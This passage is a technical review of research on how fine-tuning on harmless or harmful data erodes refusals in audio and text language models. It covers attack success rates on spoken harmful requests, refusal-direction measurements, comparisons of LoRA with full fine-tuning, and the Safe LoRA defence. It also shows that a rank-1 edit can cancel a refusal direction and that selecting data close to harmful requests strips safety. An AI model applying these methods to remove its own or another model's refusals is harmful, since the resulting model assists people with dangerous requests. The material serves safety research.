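The image experiments added a new kind of input to text models. In April 2026, researchers published what they describe as the first systematic study of a later step, in which developers use additional harmless recordings to fine-tune a model that already understands speech. One of their three models answered 4.62% of harmful spoken requests before this training and 87.12% afterwards. They used LoRA throughout, so the results show how much safety can vary when the training scope stays the same, but not whether full fine-tuning or projector-only training would have been safer.

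### The three models and their training

The models were Kimi-Audio 7B, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. All three use encoders from the Whisper family of speech-recognition networks. Audio Flamingo 3 sends the encoder's output through a two-layer projector. Qwen2.5-Omni passes it to the backbone without such a projector, and Kimi-Audio combines it with the output of a second encoder that converts speech into a limited set of codes.

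The researchers froze the encoders and projectors and trained only LoRA adapters on the backbones. The adapters covered all the attention and feed-forward matrices in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, and they covered all the linear layers of the text-producing part of Qwen2.5-Omni. Fine-tuning started from the finished audio models, so the "before" figures already include any effect of the original audio training on the text backbone.

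The main training set, SD-QA, has 6,083 recordings of native speakers from 11 accent regions reading factual questions, such as when the polio vaccine was developed. For the safety tests, the researchers used Google's text-to-speech software to turn the 520 requests in AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench into speech. The table gives the ASR before and after training on a selected part of SD-QA.

| Model | LoRA rank | Learning rate | AdvBench ASR, before / after (%) | SafetyBench ASR, before / after (%) |
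|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 16 | 0.0002 | 4.62 / 87.12 | 14.16 / 26.30 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16 | 0.00002 | 7.69 / 24.42 | 11.71 / 21.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8 | 0.0001 | 0.19 / 30.09 | 3.41 / 24.92 |

These are among the worst results for each model, and Audio Flamingo 3 reached 32.12% on AdvBench with a different selection of SD-QA. The researchers attribute the differences between models to how each one carries sound into the backbone. Learning rate is another possible explanation, because the models trained at higher rates lost more safety on AdvBench. Three models are too few to separate the two explanations.

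### How the choice of harmless data changed the result

The researchers did not pick the recordings at random. They represented each harmless recording and each harmful request as a vector, and gave every harmless recording i a score

d(i) = minⱼ [1 − cos(bᵢ, hⱼ)]

where bᵢ is its vector and hⱼ is the vector of harmful request j. A low score means that at least one harmful request lies close by. They then trained on the closest 25%, 50% or 75%. The vectors came from Whisper, from a model of sound alone or from a model that compares the meanings of transcripts, so "close" had several senses. By Whisper's vectors, the polio question was one of the closest to a harmful request, in this case one for instructions on hacking a corporate network.

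Kimi-Audio reached its 87.12% attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning on the quarter of SD-QA closest in meaning to harmful requests. When the researchers trained it on the farthest quarter, with the same LoRA settings and number of recordings, its ASR was 3.27%, slightly below its rate before fine-tuning. Adding café noise to the closest quarter lowered the ASR to 0.96%, and adding traffic noise lowered it to 18.46%. All four runs had the same number of trainable weights, so that number can't explain the differences in safety loss.

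Other harmless datasets also gave very different results. Qwen2.5-Omni's AdvBench rate stayed below 2% after training on synthetic recordings of trivia questions or on spoken multiple-choice questions, but the multiple-choice questions raised Kimi-Audio's rate to as much as 71.15%. Training on examples with written-out reasoning barely changed the AdvBench rates of the two models tested and lowered their SafetyBench rates. The researchers saw Qwen2.5-Omni start to comply with a harmful request and then correct itself while reasoning.

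The ASR of 87% is closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary developer should expect from harmless speech data, because the researchers selected recordings for their closeness to harmful requests that included AdvBench, which they then used as a test. Some of the results also look erratic. When they trained Kimi-Audio on the 25%, 50% and 75% of recordings farthest from harmful requests in sound, ASR was 2.12%, 21.54% and 8.18%. Unless the 50% selection was unusual in some way, this suggests that ASR can vary by many percentage points between single runs.

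### Training on recordings and on their transcripts

To see whether speech itself mattered, the researchers fine-tuned two of the models on transcripts of the same selected questions, keeping the LoRA configuration unchanged and still testing with spoken requests. With the closest 25% of questions by meaning, Audio Flamingo 3's AdvBench ASR rose from 7.69% to 20.19% after training on recordings but fell to 2.12% after training on transcripts. Qwen2.5-Omni's ASR rose from 0.19% in both cases, but more after training on transcripts (16.35%) than on recordings (9.42%).

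The researchers argue that Audio Flamingo 3's projector places speech in a region of the backbone's input space far from text. Training on recordings would then change how the backbone handles that region, where its refusals were already less secure, while training on text would have little effect on that region. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text vectors would overlap, so either kind of training could weaken refusals. The explanation fits both results, but it is based on two models that also differ in learning rate and in how safe they were before fine-tuning.

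All the harmful test requests were spoken, so the comparison does not measure how training on speech or on text affects refusals of written requests. If the explanation for Audio Flamingo 3 is correct, a model fine-tuned on recordings might still refuse written requests normally.

### Losing refusal and losing detection

A model can stop refusing harmful requests because it no longer recognises the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. In text models, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) treats harmfulness and refusal as separate internal representations. The audio researchers conclude that their fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests but stopped refusing them.

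They measured refusal with a refusal direction like the one D'Incà and colleagues used for images, which is the average hidden state on refused requests minus the average on answered ones. They computed it from the original model's responses to the spoken AdvBench requests. At each layer of each fine-tuned model, they calculated how far the hidden states pointed along this direction, averaged over all 520 requests. In both models they examined, the value before fine-tuning rose steeply in layers 20 to 26 of 28.

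Audio Flamingo 3's signal at layer 26 fell from about 186 to 34 after training on the closest 25% of the recordings and to 8 after training on the closest 75%. The attack success rates were 20.19% and 32.12%, so the model refused less often when the signal was weaker. Training on 25% of the transcripts left the signal near its original strength, which is consistent with the low attack success rate in that run.

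The measurement is much less convincing for Qwen2.5-Omni. The original model refused 519 requests and answered one, so the direction depends on the hidden state for a single recording. Its value at layer 26 fell from about 310 to 37 after training on recordings and to 42 after training on transcripts. The researchers describe the suppression as deeper after training on transcripts, but these figures put it slightly lower, even though the ASR was seven points higher, so the signal doesn't track the behaviour closely here. Even in Audio Flamingo 3, a weak signal so near the output may only reflect that the model is about to answer, as with the deep-layer differences in image-adapted Llama-2-Chat.

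The evidence that the model could still detect harmful requests after fine-tuning is more indirect. One argument is that the Whisper encoder was frozen, so it represented each request exactly as before. But this guarantees only that the backbone still receives the words. Whisper represents speech, and the model presumably recognises harmful requests in the backbone, which LoRA did change. In the researchers' plots, Whisper's vectors for harmful and harmless recordings are heavily mixed.

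General ability also held up fairly well. On a spoken version of BIG-Bench Hard, Kimi-Audio fell from 63.7% to 58.4% and Audio Flamingo 3 from 52.5% to 48.5%, while Qwen2.5-Omni rose slightly. The models' loss of refusals was therefore not part of a general collapse in ability, though a model can solve reasoning problems and still fail to detect that a request is dangerous.

The best evidence that the fine-tuned models can still detect harmful requests is that a system prompt restored their refusals. When the researchers began each conversation with an instruction to refuse illegal, harmful or dangerous requests, ASR on AdvBench dropped to zero in Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and to 0.58% in Qwen2.5-Omni. A model has to recognise harmful requests to apply this instruction selectively, but the results for this defence cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused nearly everything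 would score just as well. It is also unclear whether the prompt would work as well on the Kimi-Audio version with an ASR of 87.12%, because the version they tested had an ASR of 65.58% without the prompt.

Repeating the test with harmless requests would show whether the model refused only harmful ones. Training a classifier to separate harmful from harmless speech using the backbone's hidden states, before and after fine-tuning, would test detection more directly. If the classifier's accuracy held while refusals fell, the backbone would still be detecting harm even though fine-tuning had changed it.

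If the researchers are right, the weights retain both the knowledge of what is harmful and the ability to refuse, but fine-tuning has changed what the model does by default. The fall in refusals still counts as safety forgetting, though "forgetting" would be a slightly misleading word for it. This would also explain how a few hundred training steps on trivia could reduce refusals so much, because weakening the link between recognizing harm and refusing should take less training than erasing either ability.

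### The same request in writing and in speech

Speech allows a cleaner comparison with text than images do, because a recording can contain the same request as a written prompt. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison using AdvBench on models that are now old, and scored the responses by string matching.

| System | Written requests refused (%) | Spoken requests refused (%) |
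|---|---|---|
| Whisper transcript given to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96.54 | 98.08 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 98.46 | 11.35 |
| DiVA | 99.23 | 98.27 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 96.73 | 96.73 |
| VITA | 95.19 | 26.73 |
| Mini-Omni2 | 92.88 | 57.50 |
| Mini-Omni | 86.35 | 37.12 |

The first two rows share a backbone. LLaMA-Omni's developers tuned their copy further, and it still refused written requests at least as often as the original. But it became much worse at following detailed written instructions, with its strict accuracy on IFEval falling from 73.91% to 45.38%. Image training had the opposite effect on Llama-2-Chat, which kept its general ability but lost refusals on text. However, testing with jailbreaks might have exposed damage to LLaMA-Omni's text refusals too.

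LLaMA-Omni refused only 11.35% of harmful spoken requests. It may have understood speech poorly, since it scored 25.93% on spoken four-option questions, about the same as guessing. But DiVA scored 25.76% on those questions and refused 98.27% of the harmful requests, so poor comprehension doesn't necessarily reduce refusals.

Counting refusal phrases can also exaggerate the danger. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) reports both a non-refusal rate and an unsafe rate. When instructions were spoken instead of written, the non-refusal rate of SALMONN 7B, an older model, rose by 67.14%, but its unsafe rate rose by only 4.47%. These figures are probably percentage points, in which case most of the requests that the model no longer refused did not get an unsafe answer. Most of the other models tested were also less safe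 with speech on both measures, and many varied considerably with the speaker's emotion.

More recent results are better for requests whose wording is harmful. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) tested leading open and closed models on matched text and audio and found that they refused such requests about as often in either form. They failed much more often when the words were harmless and the risk lay in who was speaking or what was happening in the background. The paper traced these failures to models missing the cue, noticing it but not acting on it, or not knowing the right response. The first two correspond to losing detection and losing refusal, though these models may never have had those abilities.

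If training has changed the backbone, a difference between the model's responses to written and spoken requests can't be attributed to the unfamiliar input alone. Training may have taught the backbone to answer spoken requests, as seems to have happened when Audio Flamingo 3 was fine-tuned on recordings. Freezing the backbone would rule out this explanation.

### Speech models with frozen backbones

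Several audio language models keep the text backbone frozen during training. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Speech Large Language Models* (2025) describes freezing the backbone and training an adapter as a common remedy for forgetting, and gives Freeze-Omni as an example. Freeze-Omni's developers trained the speech encoder and the adapter but not the text model. *Alignment Is All You Need* (2026) freezes both the text model and the encoder and trains only the projector.

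*Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026) combines a frozen Whisper encoder with a frozen 8-billion-parameter backbone and trains the projector to turn speech into text-like vectors. *SpeechMapper* (2026) first trains a projector using only the backbone's embedding layer, then refines it with the whole backbone frozen. If models fail to refuse spoken requests because the speech vectors are unfamiliar, both designs should help, since the backbone should respond to text-like vectors as it would to a transcript. The pipeline in Chen and colleagues' table is the extreme case, because its backbone receives an actual transcript, and it refused 98.08% of spoken requests.

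Freezing the original weights doesn't always protect text behaviour. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) inserts new trainable layers into a text model and freezes all the existing ones. The paper examines how the placement of the new layers affects performance on text tasks, so text passes through them too. A model built this way could therefore stop refusing harmful text requests even though its original weights are unchanged.

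Researchers have argued for freezing the backbone to preserve reasoning, instruction following and general language ability, but no published safety test appears to compare a frozen-backbone speech model with a matched model whose backbone was trained. DiVA and LLaMA-Omni differ greatly in how often they refuse spoken prompts, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, because they have different backbones and Chen and colleagues don't say which of DiVA's weights its developers trained.

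*Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) studied capability by training speech versions of four text models, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, and testing each on both text and speech. On average, performance on speech was about 25% below the original model's performance on text. The paper attributed a drop of 8.79% to damage from fine-tuning, which also lowered performance on text, and a further 16.46% to poor alignment between speech and text. Running AdvBench and a set of safe requests through the same models, together with a projector-only version of each, would provide the missing safety comparison.

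## LoRA and full fine-tuning compared on code and mathematics

The belief that LoRA protects what a model already knows comes largely from experiments on text. In the best-known one, from 2024, Biderman and colleagues trained the same language model on code and on mathematics, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, but did not measure refusal. LoRA forgot much less on code, though it usually learned less too, and on mathematics it forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning when its rank was high.

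### Results on new and old skills

Biderman and colleagues started every run from Llama-2-7B, the pretrained model that Meta later turned into Llama-2-Chat. They trained it in two ways on each subject. In continued pretraining, the model learned to predict up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, either Python code or web pages about mathematics. In instruction tuning, it learned from questions with answers, either 73 million tokens of programming tasks or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems, for up to 16 epochs (passes through the data). The researchers compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. LoRA adapted all seven matrices in each layer, with α set to twice the rank.

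The study measured learning with HumanEval and GSM8K. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, each counted as solved if the model's code passes the tests, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The study measured forgetting by how far average accuracy fell on three multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag the model chooses how an everyday scene continues, in WinoGrande it chooses which noun a pronoun refers to, and in ARC-Challenge it answers school science questions. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new skill, then the average accuracy retained on the three multiple-choice tests, both in per cent.

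| Training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 | LoRA, rank 64 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3 / 54.5 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 16.2 / 63.5 |
| Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | 29.3 / 61.8 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 15.8 / 63.7 |
| Code instructions, 4 epochs | 47.0 / 51.2 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 35.8 / 65.2 |
| Mathematics instructions, 4 epochs | 64.2 / 59.0 | 62.5 / 59.9 | 62.4 / 60.8 | 58.0 / 61.6 |

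After training on 20 billion tokens of code, full fine-tuning had retained 7.2 points less than LoRA at rank 256. It scored 3.9 points higher on the HumanEval programming benchmark, a difference of only about six problems. When trained on mathematical web pages, LoRA at rank 256 forgot roughly as much as full fine-tuning and learned far less. Among the LoRA runs, those with lower ranks learned less and forgot less in every row of the table.

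The difference between code and mathematics may come from how closely each resembles ordinary English. Biderman and colleagues found the least forgetting with the mathematical web pages, which are mostly English sentences. The answers in visual instruction data are also ordinary English. If this explanation is right, adapting a backbone to images should give a result closer to the one for mathematics than the one for code. The analogy is loose, though, because the image vectors are unlike the backbone's earlier inputs.

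The choice of learning rates may have skewed one of the table's comparisons. Biderman and colleagues tested a range of rates for each method and chose those that taught the new skill best. On instruction data, LoRA did best at 0.0005 for code and 0.0002 for mathematics, while full fine-tuning did best at 0.00005 and 0.00001. They recommend setting LoRA's rate about ten times higher than the rate for full fine-tuning. For continued pretraining on code, however, their appendix lists 0.00001 for both methods. If LoRA needed a higher rate there too, it was undertrained, which would reduce both its learning and its forgetting. The table's first row, which covers this training and shows one of the widest gaps in retained accuracy, may therefore overstate how well LoRA prevents forgetting and understate how well it learns.

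### Learning-forgetting curves

A model that changes less will usually forget less, whatever the method. Biderman and colleagues call this trivial, so they ask whether LoRA can reach the same new skill as full fine-tuning with less forgetting. They plotted each model's new skill against its retained accuracy. With more training, a model gains skill and retains less accuracy, so each method traces a curve. At a given level of skill, the method that retains more accuracy offers the better trade-off.

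When trained on code instructions, LoRA clearly retained more than full fine-tuning at a similar HumanEval score. Rank 256 reached 49.8% on HumanEval after four epochs, with retention of 63.1%. Full fine-tuning took eight epochs to reach 49.7%, with retention of only 44.6%. Adding attention dropout or weight decay, two standard ways to restrain training, did not bring full fine-tuning close to LoRA's retention. LoRA models also wrote more varied solutions than fully fine-tuned ones, closer to the variety of the original model.

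When LoRA and full fine-tuning are trained on raw code to similar skill levels, most of the difference in retention disappears. LoRA at rank 256 reached 22.4% on HumanEval after 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning reached 21.8% after 4 billion. At those points, LoRA retained 61.7% and full fine-tuning 59.9%, a gap of 1.8 points, compared with 7.2 points after equal training.

In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting. After 4 billion tokens of web pages, it scored 22.4% on GSM8K and retained 62.9%. The best rank-256 LoRA model, after 16 billion tokens, scored 20.3% and retained 62.0%. On mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning scored 64.1% after two epochs and retained 59.9%, while rank-256 LoRA retained the same share after four epochs but scored 62.5%. The paper's title, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, describes the average tendency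 well enough, but LoRA isn't necessarily the better choice for a developer who needs a certain level of skill.

In an appendix, Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on data closer to that used in multimodal training: Tülu-v2-mix, about 326,000 samples of conversations, reasoning, science problems and code. After two epochs, full fine-tuning retained 66.0%, compared with 64.9 to 65.3% for the three LoRA ranks, and its conversation score was at least as good. By the sixth epoch the order had reversed, with 62.1% for full fine-tuning and 62.9 to 65.7% for LoRA. LLaVA-1.5 trains on its instruction data for about one epoch, so the two-epoch result is more relevant. A difference of about one point between single runs is weak evidence that full fine-tuning forgets less, but it does not support the idea that LoRA would have protected the backbone.

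### The rank of a full fine-tuning update

LoRA restricts each matrix's update to rank r. To see how much of a restriction this is, Biderman and colleagues examined the updates that full fine-tuning makes when nothing limits their rank. They took the difference between the trained and the original matrix and computed its singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

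W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular value decomposition splits a weight update into pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece is a column uᵢ times a row vᵢᵀ, both of length 1, scaled by the singular value σᵢ, which gives the piece's size. A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16 pieces. For the full updates, Biderman and colleagues counted how many pieces were needed to reach 90% of the variance, which is the sum of the squared singular values.

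Approximating the weight changes from full fine-tuning required a rank 10 to 100 times that usually used in LoRA, even at the earliest checkpoint analysed, after 0.25 billion tokens of code. For one 4,096 by 4,096 attention matrix, it took more than 1,500 rank-one components. The required rank rose with further training. It was higher in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last layers.

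Biderman and colleagues suggest that the high rank of the weight changes in full fine-tuning may explain why LoRA falls behind on hard material. But a high rank doesn't show that all those directions were necessary. They point out that adding a little random noise to a matrix produces a similar spread of singular values, and that a good low-rank solution might exist even if full fine-tuning doesn't find it. They also analysed rank only for continued pretraining on code, where LoRA lagged the most. On their instruction data, LoRA at rank 256 nearly matched or exceeded full fine-tuning, so much of the extra rank may be dispensable there.

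Rank also does not measure the size of an update. A rank-16 update with large singular values can change a matrix more than a rank-1,500 update with tiny ones.

### Forgetting at equal accuracy

If LoRA forgets less only because it learns less, it should lose that advantage when compared with a fully fine-tuned model that is equally good at the new task. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* with RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. They trained it on six classification tasks, using full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks from 1 to 64, then measured how much worse it had become at predicting words in a sample of its pretraining text.

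LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning on all six tasks, and the two methods' accuracy was close on most of them. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning scored 87.5% and LoRA between 86.8 and 87.4%. The gap was wider on WinoGrande, where full fine-tuning scored 65.8% and LoRA between 62.1 and 65.5%. Learning less therefore can't fully explain why LoRA forgets less, at least for a small model on easy tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues also report less forgetting with LoRA in Llama-2-7B, but they took those checkpoints from Biderman and colleagues, so this is not an independent result.

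The main exception comes from the same paper. Rank-8 LoRA models trained on MNLI at several learning rates reached similar accuracy, but those trained at high rates forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model did. LoRA also forgot considerably more with the scaling constant α fixed at 8 than with α set to twice the rank, again at about the same accuracy.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues traced much of LoRA's forgetting to a particular kind of change in the weight matrices. They decomposed each matrix before and after training, this time the whole matrix and not only the update. The columns uᵢ, called singular vectors, are the main directions in which the matrix sends its output. After full fine-tuning, each of the largest ones still lay close to one in the original matrix. After LoRA, some of the largest were new. They call a singular vector y of the trained matrix an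 intruder dimension if

maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where the xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix and ε is a threshold. In other words, y doesn't resemble any direction that was there before.

Adding a large rank-one term λvvᵀ to a matrix, with v chosen at random, shows how this can happen. In a space of thousands of dimensions, v will be nearly at right angles to each existing singular vector. If λ exceeds the largest existing singular value, v becomes the matrix's leading direction. LoRA has to fit everything it learns into a few rank-one terms, so some of them can grow large enough to dominate. Llama-2-7B had intruder dimensions at LoRA ranks up to 256, but a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none.

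In the MNLI runs, the number of intruder dimensions rose almost in step with forgetting (a rank correlation of 0.97). In the Llama models the correlation was 0.59. Neither family showed a significant link with accuracy on the new task. To test for a causal effect, Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the largest intruder dimension in each matrix of a finished model:

W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)uσvᵀ

Here W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is the update and uσvᵀ is the intruder dimension's component, so λ = 1 leaves the model unchanged and λ = 0 removes the component. In the rank-256 mathematics model, setting λ = 0.3 reversed 33.3% of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. Shrinking an original direction of similar size instead increased forgetting.

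This is good evidence that intruder dimensions cause some of LoRA's forgetting, though the share varies. In the code models of ranks 64 and 256, the same reduction undid only about 13% of the forgetting, and the models lost 4 to 5% of their accuracy. Intruder dimensions help to explain why one LoRA run forgets more than another, but they can't explain why full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA, because fully fine-tuned models have almost none.

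Intruder dimensions may also matter when a model goes through several rounds of training, as most multimodal models do. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the weights before starting the next. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and LoRA lost its earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for BERT, a similar small model. Over five repeated runs, average forgetting was 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But full fine-tuning still finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA may have forgotten less because it had learned less.

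### Later comparisons

LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning only under some conditions. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with a separate sweep of learning rates for each LoRA rank from 1 to 512. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA learned as fast as full fine-tuning and ended at the same loss. Low-rank LoRA kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because the adapter ran out of capacity.

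LoRA needed about ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning and worked best when it adapted all the matrices. Adapting only the attention matrices gave worse results, even with the same number of trainable parameters. In reinforcement learning, rank 1 was enough. Thinking Machines explains this by comparing the amount of information in the training signal with the size of the adapter. About 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, every attempt marked right or wrong, supply at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has about 3 million parameters.

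The study did not measure forgetting, but it is relevant to the explanation that LoRA forgets less because it learns less. LLaVA-1.5's LoRA recipe meets most of the study's conditions, and the resulting models did about as well on images as the fully fine-tuned ones. When LoRA learns about as well as full fine-tuning, a developer can't count on weaker learning to limit forgetting.

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) challenge Biderman and colleagues more directly, on how they chose the learning rates. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, they compared the two methods at every learning rate in their sweep, including checkpoints from the middle of each run, rather than only at the rate that taught the new task best. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2 trained on mathematics, instructions or code, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. They found the same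 for Llama-2-7B after one epoch on the mathematics instructions that Biderman and colleagues had used. When they used only the rate at which each method learned the new task best, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less. They note that full fine-tuning can also learn less and forget less at a lower learning rate.

Biderman and colleagues' own curves already showed an advantage for full fine-tuning on mathematics, and Liu, Wang and Zhang did not repeat the 7B comparison on code, where LoRA had its clearest advantage. They also chose the best checkpoints after measuring how much each had forgotten. Developers who measure only the new skill will choose the learning rate that gives the best performance on it, and may still find that LoRA forgets less.

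For their theory, Liu, Wang and Zhang approximate forgetting as

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where L is the pretraining loss, θ₀ holds the original weights, Δ is the change, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. There is no term proportional to Δ itself, because pretraining has already brought the loss close to a minimum. A large change along flat directions costs little under this formula, and a small change along a steep one can cost a lot. They argue that each optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, leaves the model in a place where its own kind of update does relatively little harm. This would explain why full fine-tuning forgot least with the optimiser used in pretraining, though the argument relies on simplifying assumptions.

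Other recent comparisons find no general advantage for LoRA over full fine-tuning. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) found about the same forgetting with both, and suggests that translation departs less than code from what the model already does. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) used both methods to add knowledge to Qwen2.5-1.5B. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, each method gained 168 correct answers, while full fine-tuning lost 188 and LoRA lost 176. On medical questions, LoRA lost 286 and full fine-tuning lost 264. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with five other methods that train few parameters, not with full fine-tuning. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, it ran at an unusually high learning rate and had the most forgetting.

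### Reducing forgetting within LoRA

Researchers have since tried to make LoRA forget less, which would be unnecessary if low rank gave enough protection by itself. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, estimate how sensitive the model's old abilities are to each adapter weight, using a small sample of data that stands in for the pretraining text. They then penalise changes to the sensitive weights:

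L_total = L_task + (λ/2)(w − w₀)ᵀP(w − w₀)

Here w holds the adapter weights, w₀ their starting values, and P the estimated sensitivities. With a larger λ, the model keeps more of its existing abilities but learns less from the new training. In a Llama model trained on mathematics, this method gave a better trade-off between the two than ordinary LoRA. Sliwa and colleagues worked on preserving general abilities, but in principle one could estimate P from a set of refusals and protect those instead.

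*Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) focuses on the size of the adapter's singular values. In RoBERTa, these grew during training while performance on pretraining text fell. The paper's method caps each one at a level taken from the original matrix's singular values, which reduced forgetting and improved the new skill. This agrees with the work on intruder dimensions, since a cap stops any single new direction from dominating. It also suggests that the size of the few components in a LoRA update may matter as much as their number.

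### From general knowledge to refusal

These results don't show that LoRA preserves refusals better than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, not Llama-2-Chat, so their models had no safety training to forget. The models' commonsense and scientific knowledge came from an enormous amount of text. Chat models learn to refuse in a much shorter stage at the end of training, and behavior learned that late could be easier to lose.

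The three forgetting tests also leave out most of what refusal involves, because they compare the probabilities that a model assigns to given answers and never give it the option of declining. A model could keep its full score on HellaSwag and still comply with every harmful request. Something close to this happened to Llama-2-Chat during image training. The LoRA version of LLaVA-1.5 answered more harmful requests than the fully fine-tuned version, although the two lost a similar amount of general knowledge.

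Visual instruction data also contains almost no refusals, so it probably puts more direct pressure on refusal than Python code does. The formula for pretraining loss may not apply to refusals either. It has no term proportional to the change in the weights because pretraining has nearly minimised that loss. A loss measured on refusals may not be near its minimum, so it could have such a term, and even a small change could then weaken refusals.

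There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that low rank protects refusal. If refusal depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations, as the work on refusal directions indicates, then a very simple edit can suppress it. Write that direction as a column d of length 1, and let

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

Since dᵀd = 1, multiplying by dᵀ gives dᵀW′ = dᵀW − (dᵀd)dᵀW = 0, so the new matrix contributes nothing along d for any input. The subtracted part is a column times a row, so it has rank 1, and even the smallest LoRA adapter can make this edit in each matrix it adapts. Learning to program well may require changes in hundreds of directions, in which case a rank limit restricts both the learning and the damage that comes with it, but losing refusal may require a change in only one. The rank limit doesn't prevent such an edit, though whether ordinary training tends towards it is an empirical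 question.

A poorly chosen learning rate can affect accuracy by more than the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained small models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. With 15 runs per method and the same learning rates as LLaVA-1.5, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. But LoRA's validation accuracy at that rate was 3.4 points below what it reached at a quarter of the rate, while full fine-tuning lost only 0.2 points. Learning to recognise unsafe prompts is a different task from continuing to refuse them, so the experiment does not measure forgetting.

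### Fine-tuning on harmful text

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compared the two methods on a model that already refused harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for five epochs on 100 harmful examples, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful), and a keyword search counted the answers without a refusal. MT-Bench, scored from 1 to 10, measured the quality of ordinary conversation.

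| Model | Harmfulness score | ASR (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, original | 1.058 | 3.03 | 6.31 |
| After LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76 | 4.54 |
| After full fine-tuning | 4.71 | 95.45 | 4.33 |

Hsu and colleagues describe full fine-tuning as 0.1 worse on harmfulness, though their figures differ by 0.05. LoRA had a marginally higher attack success rate. The two rates are consistent with a set of 330 requests, in which case the models would differ by one answer. Both models had lost almost all their refusals, so the test can't show which method is worse for safety.

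Fine-tuning with LoRA on deliberately harmful data removed nearly every refusal, even though it trained few parameters. The adapters had rank 8 and covered only two attention matrices per layer, for a total of 4.2 million trainable parameters, or 0.06% of the backbone's size. Training lasted about 100 steps, and LoRA apparently had no higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Limiting the number of trainable parameters this much therefore gave no detectable protection in this test.

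The direction of the update seems to matter more than the number of trainable parameters. Hsu and colleagues subtract the weights of the pretrained Llama-2 from those of the chat model, and treat the difference as what chat and safety training added. In layers where a LoRA update aligns poorly with that difference, they project the update onto it. In a model trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with the 100 harmful examples, projecting seven layers cut ASR from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summary score fell only from 50.66 to 49.79. The projection undid most of the damage and kept most of what the model had learned, without changing the number of trainable parameters.

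Hsu and colleagues also ran LoRA on harmless data, which is closer to image training. After training on about 50,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 86.67% but a harmfulness score of only 2.25, so many of the answers without a refusal must have been fairly mild. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ASR rose by only about 3% at a learning rate suited to the task. Higher learning rates weakened its safety further but badly damaged its usefulness. They report no full fine-tuning on this data, so their results don't show which method preserves more refusals when the training text is harmless.

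## Trainable parameters, training steps and learning rate as measures of change

Because LoRA and full fine-tuning usually run at different learning rates, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the choice of trainable parameters. Other experiments train the same parameters at different learning rates, or train different parts of the model. Most measure skills and only a few measure refusals, but they show that the number of trainable parameters is a poor measure of how training changes a model.

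### Formulas for the amount of change

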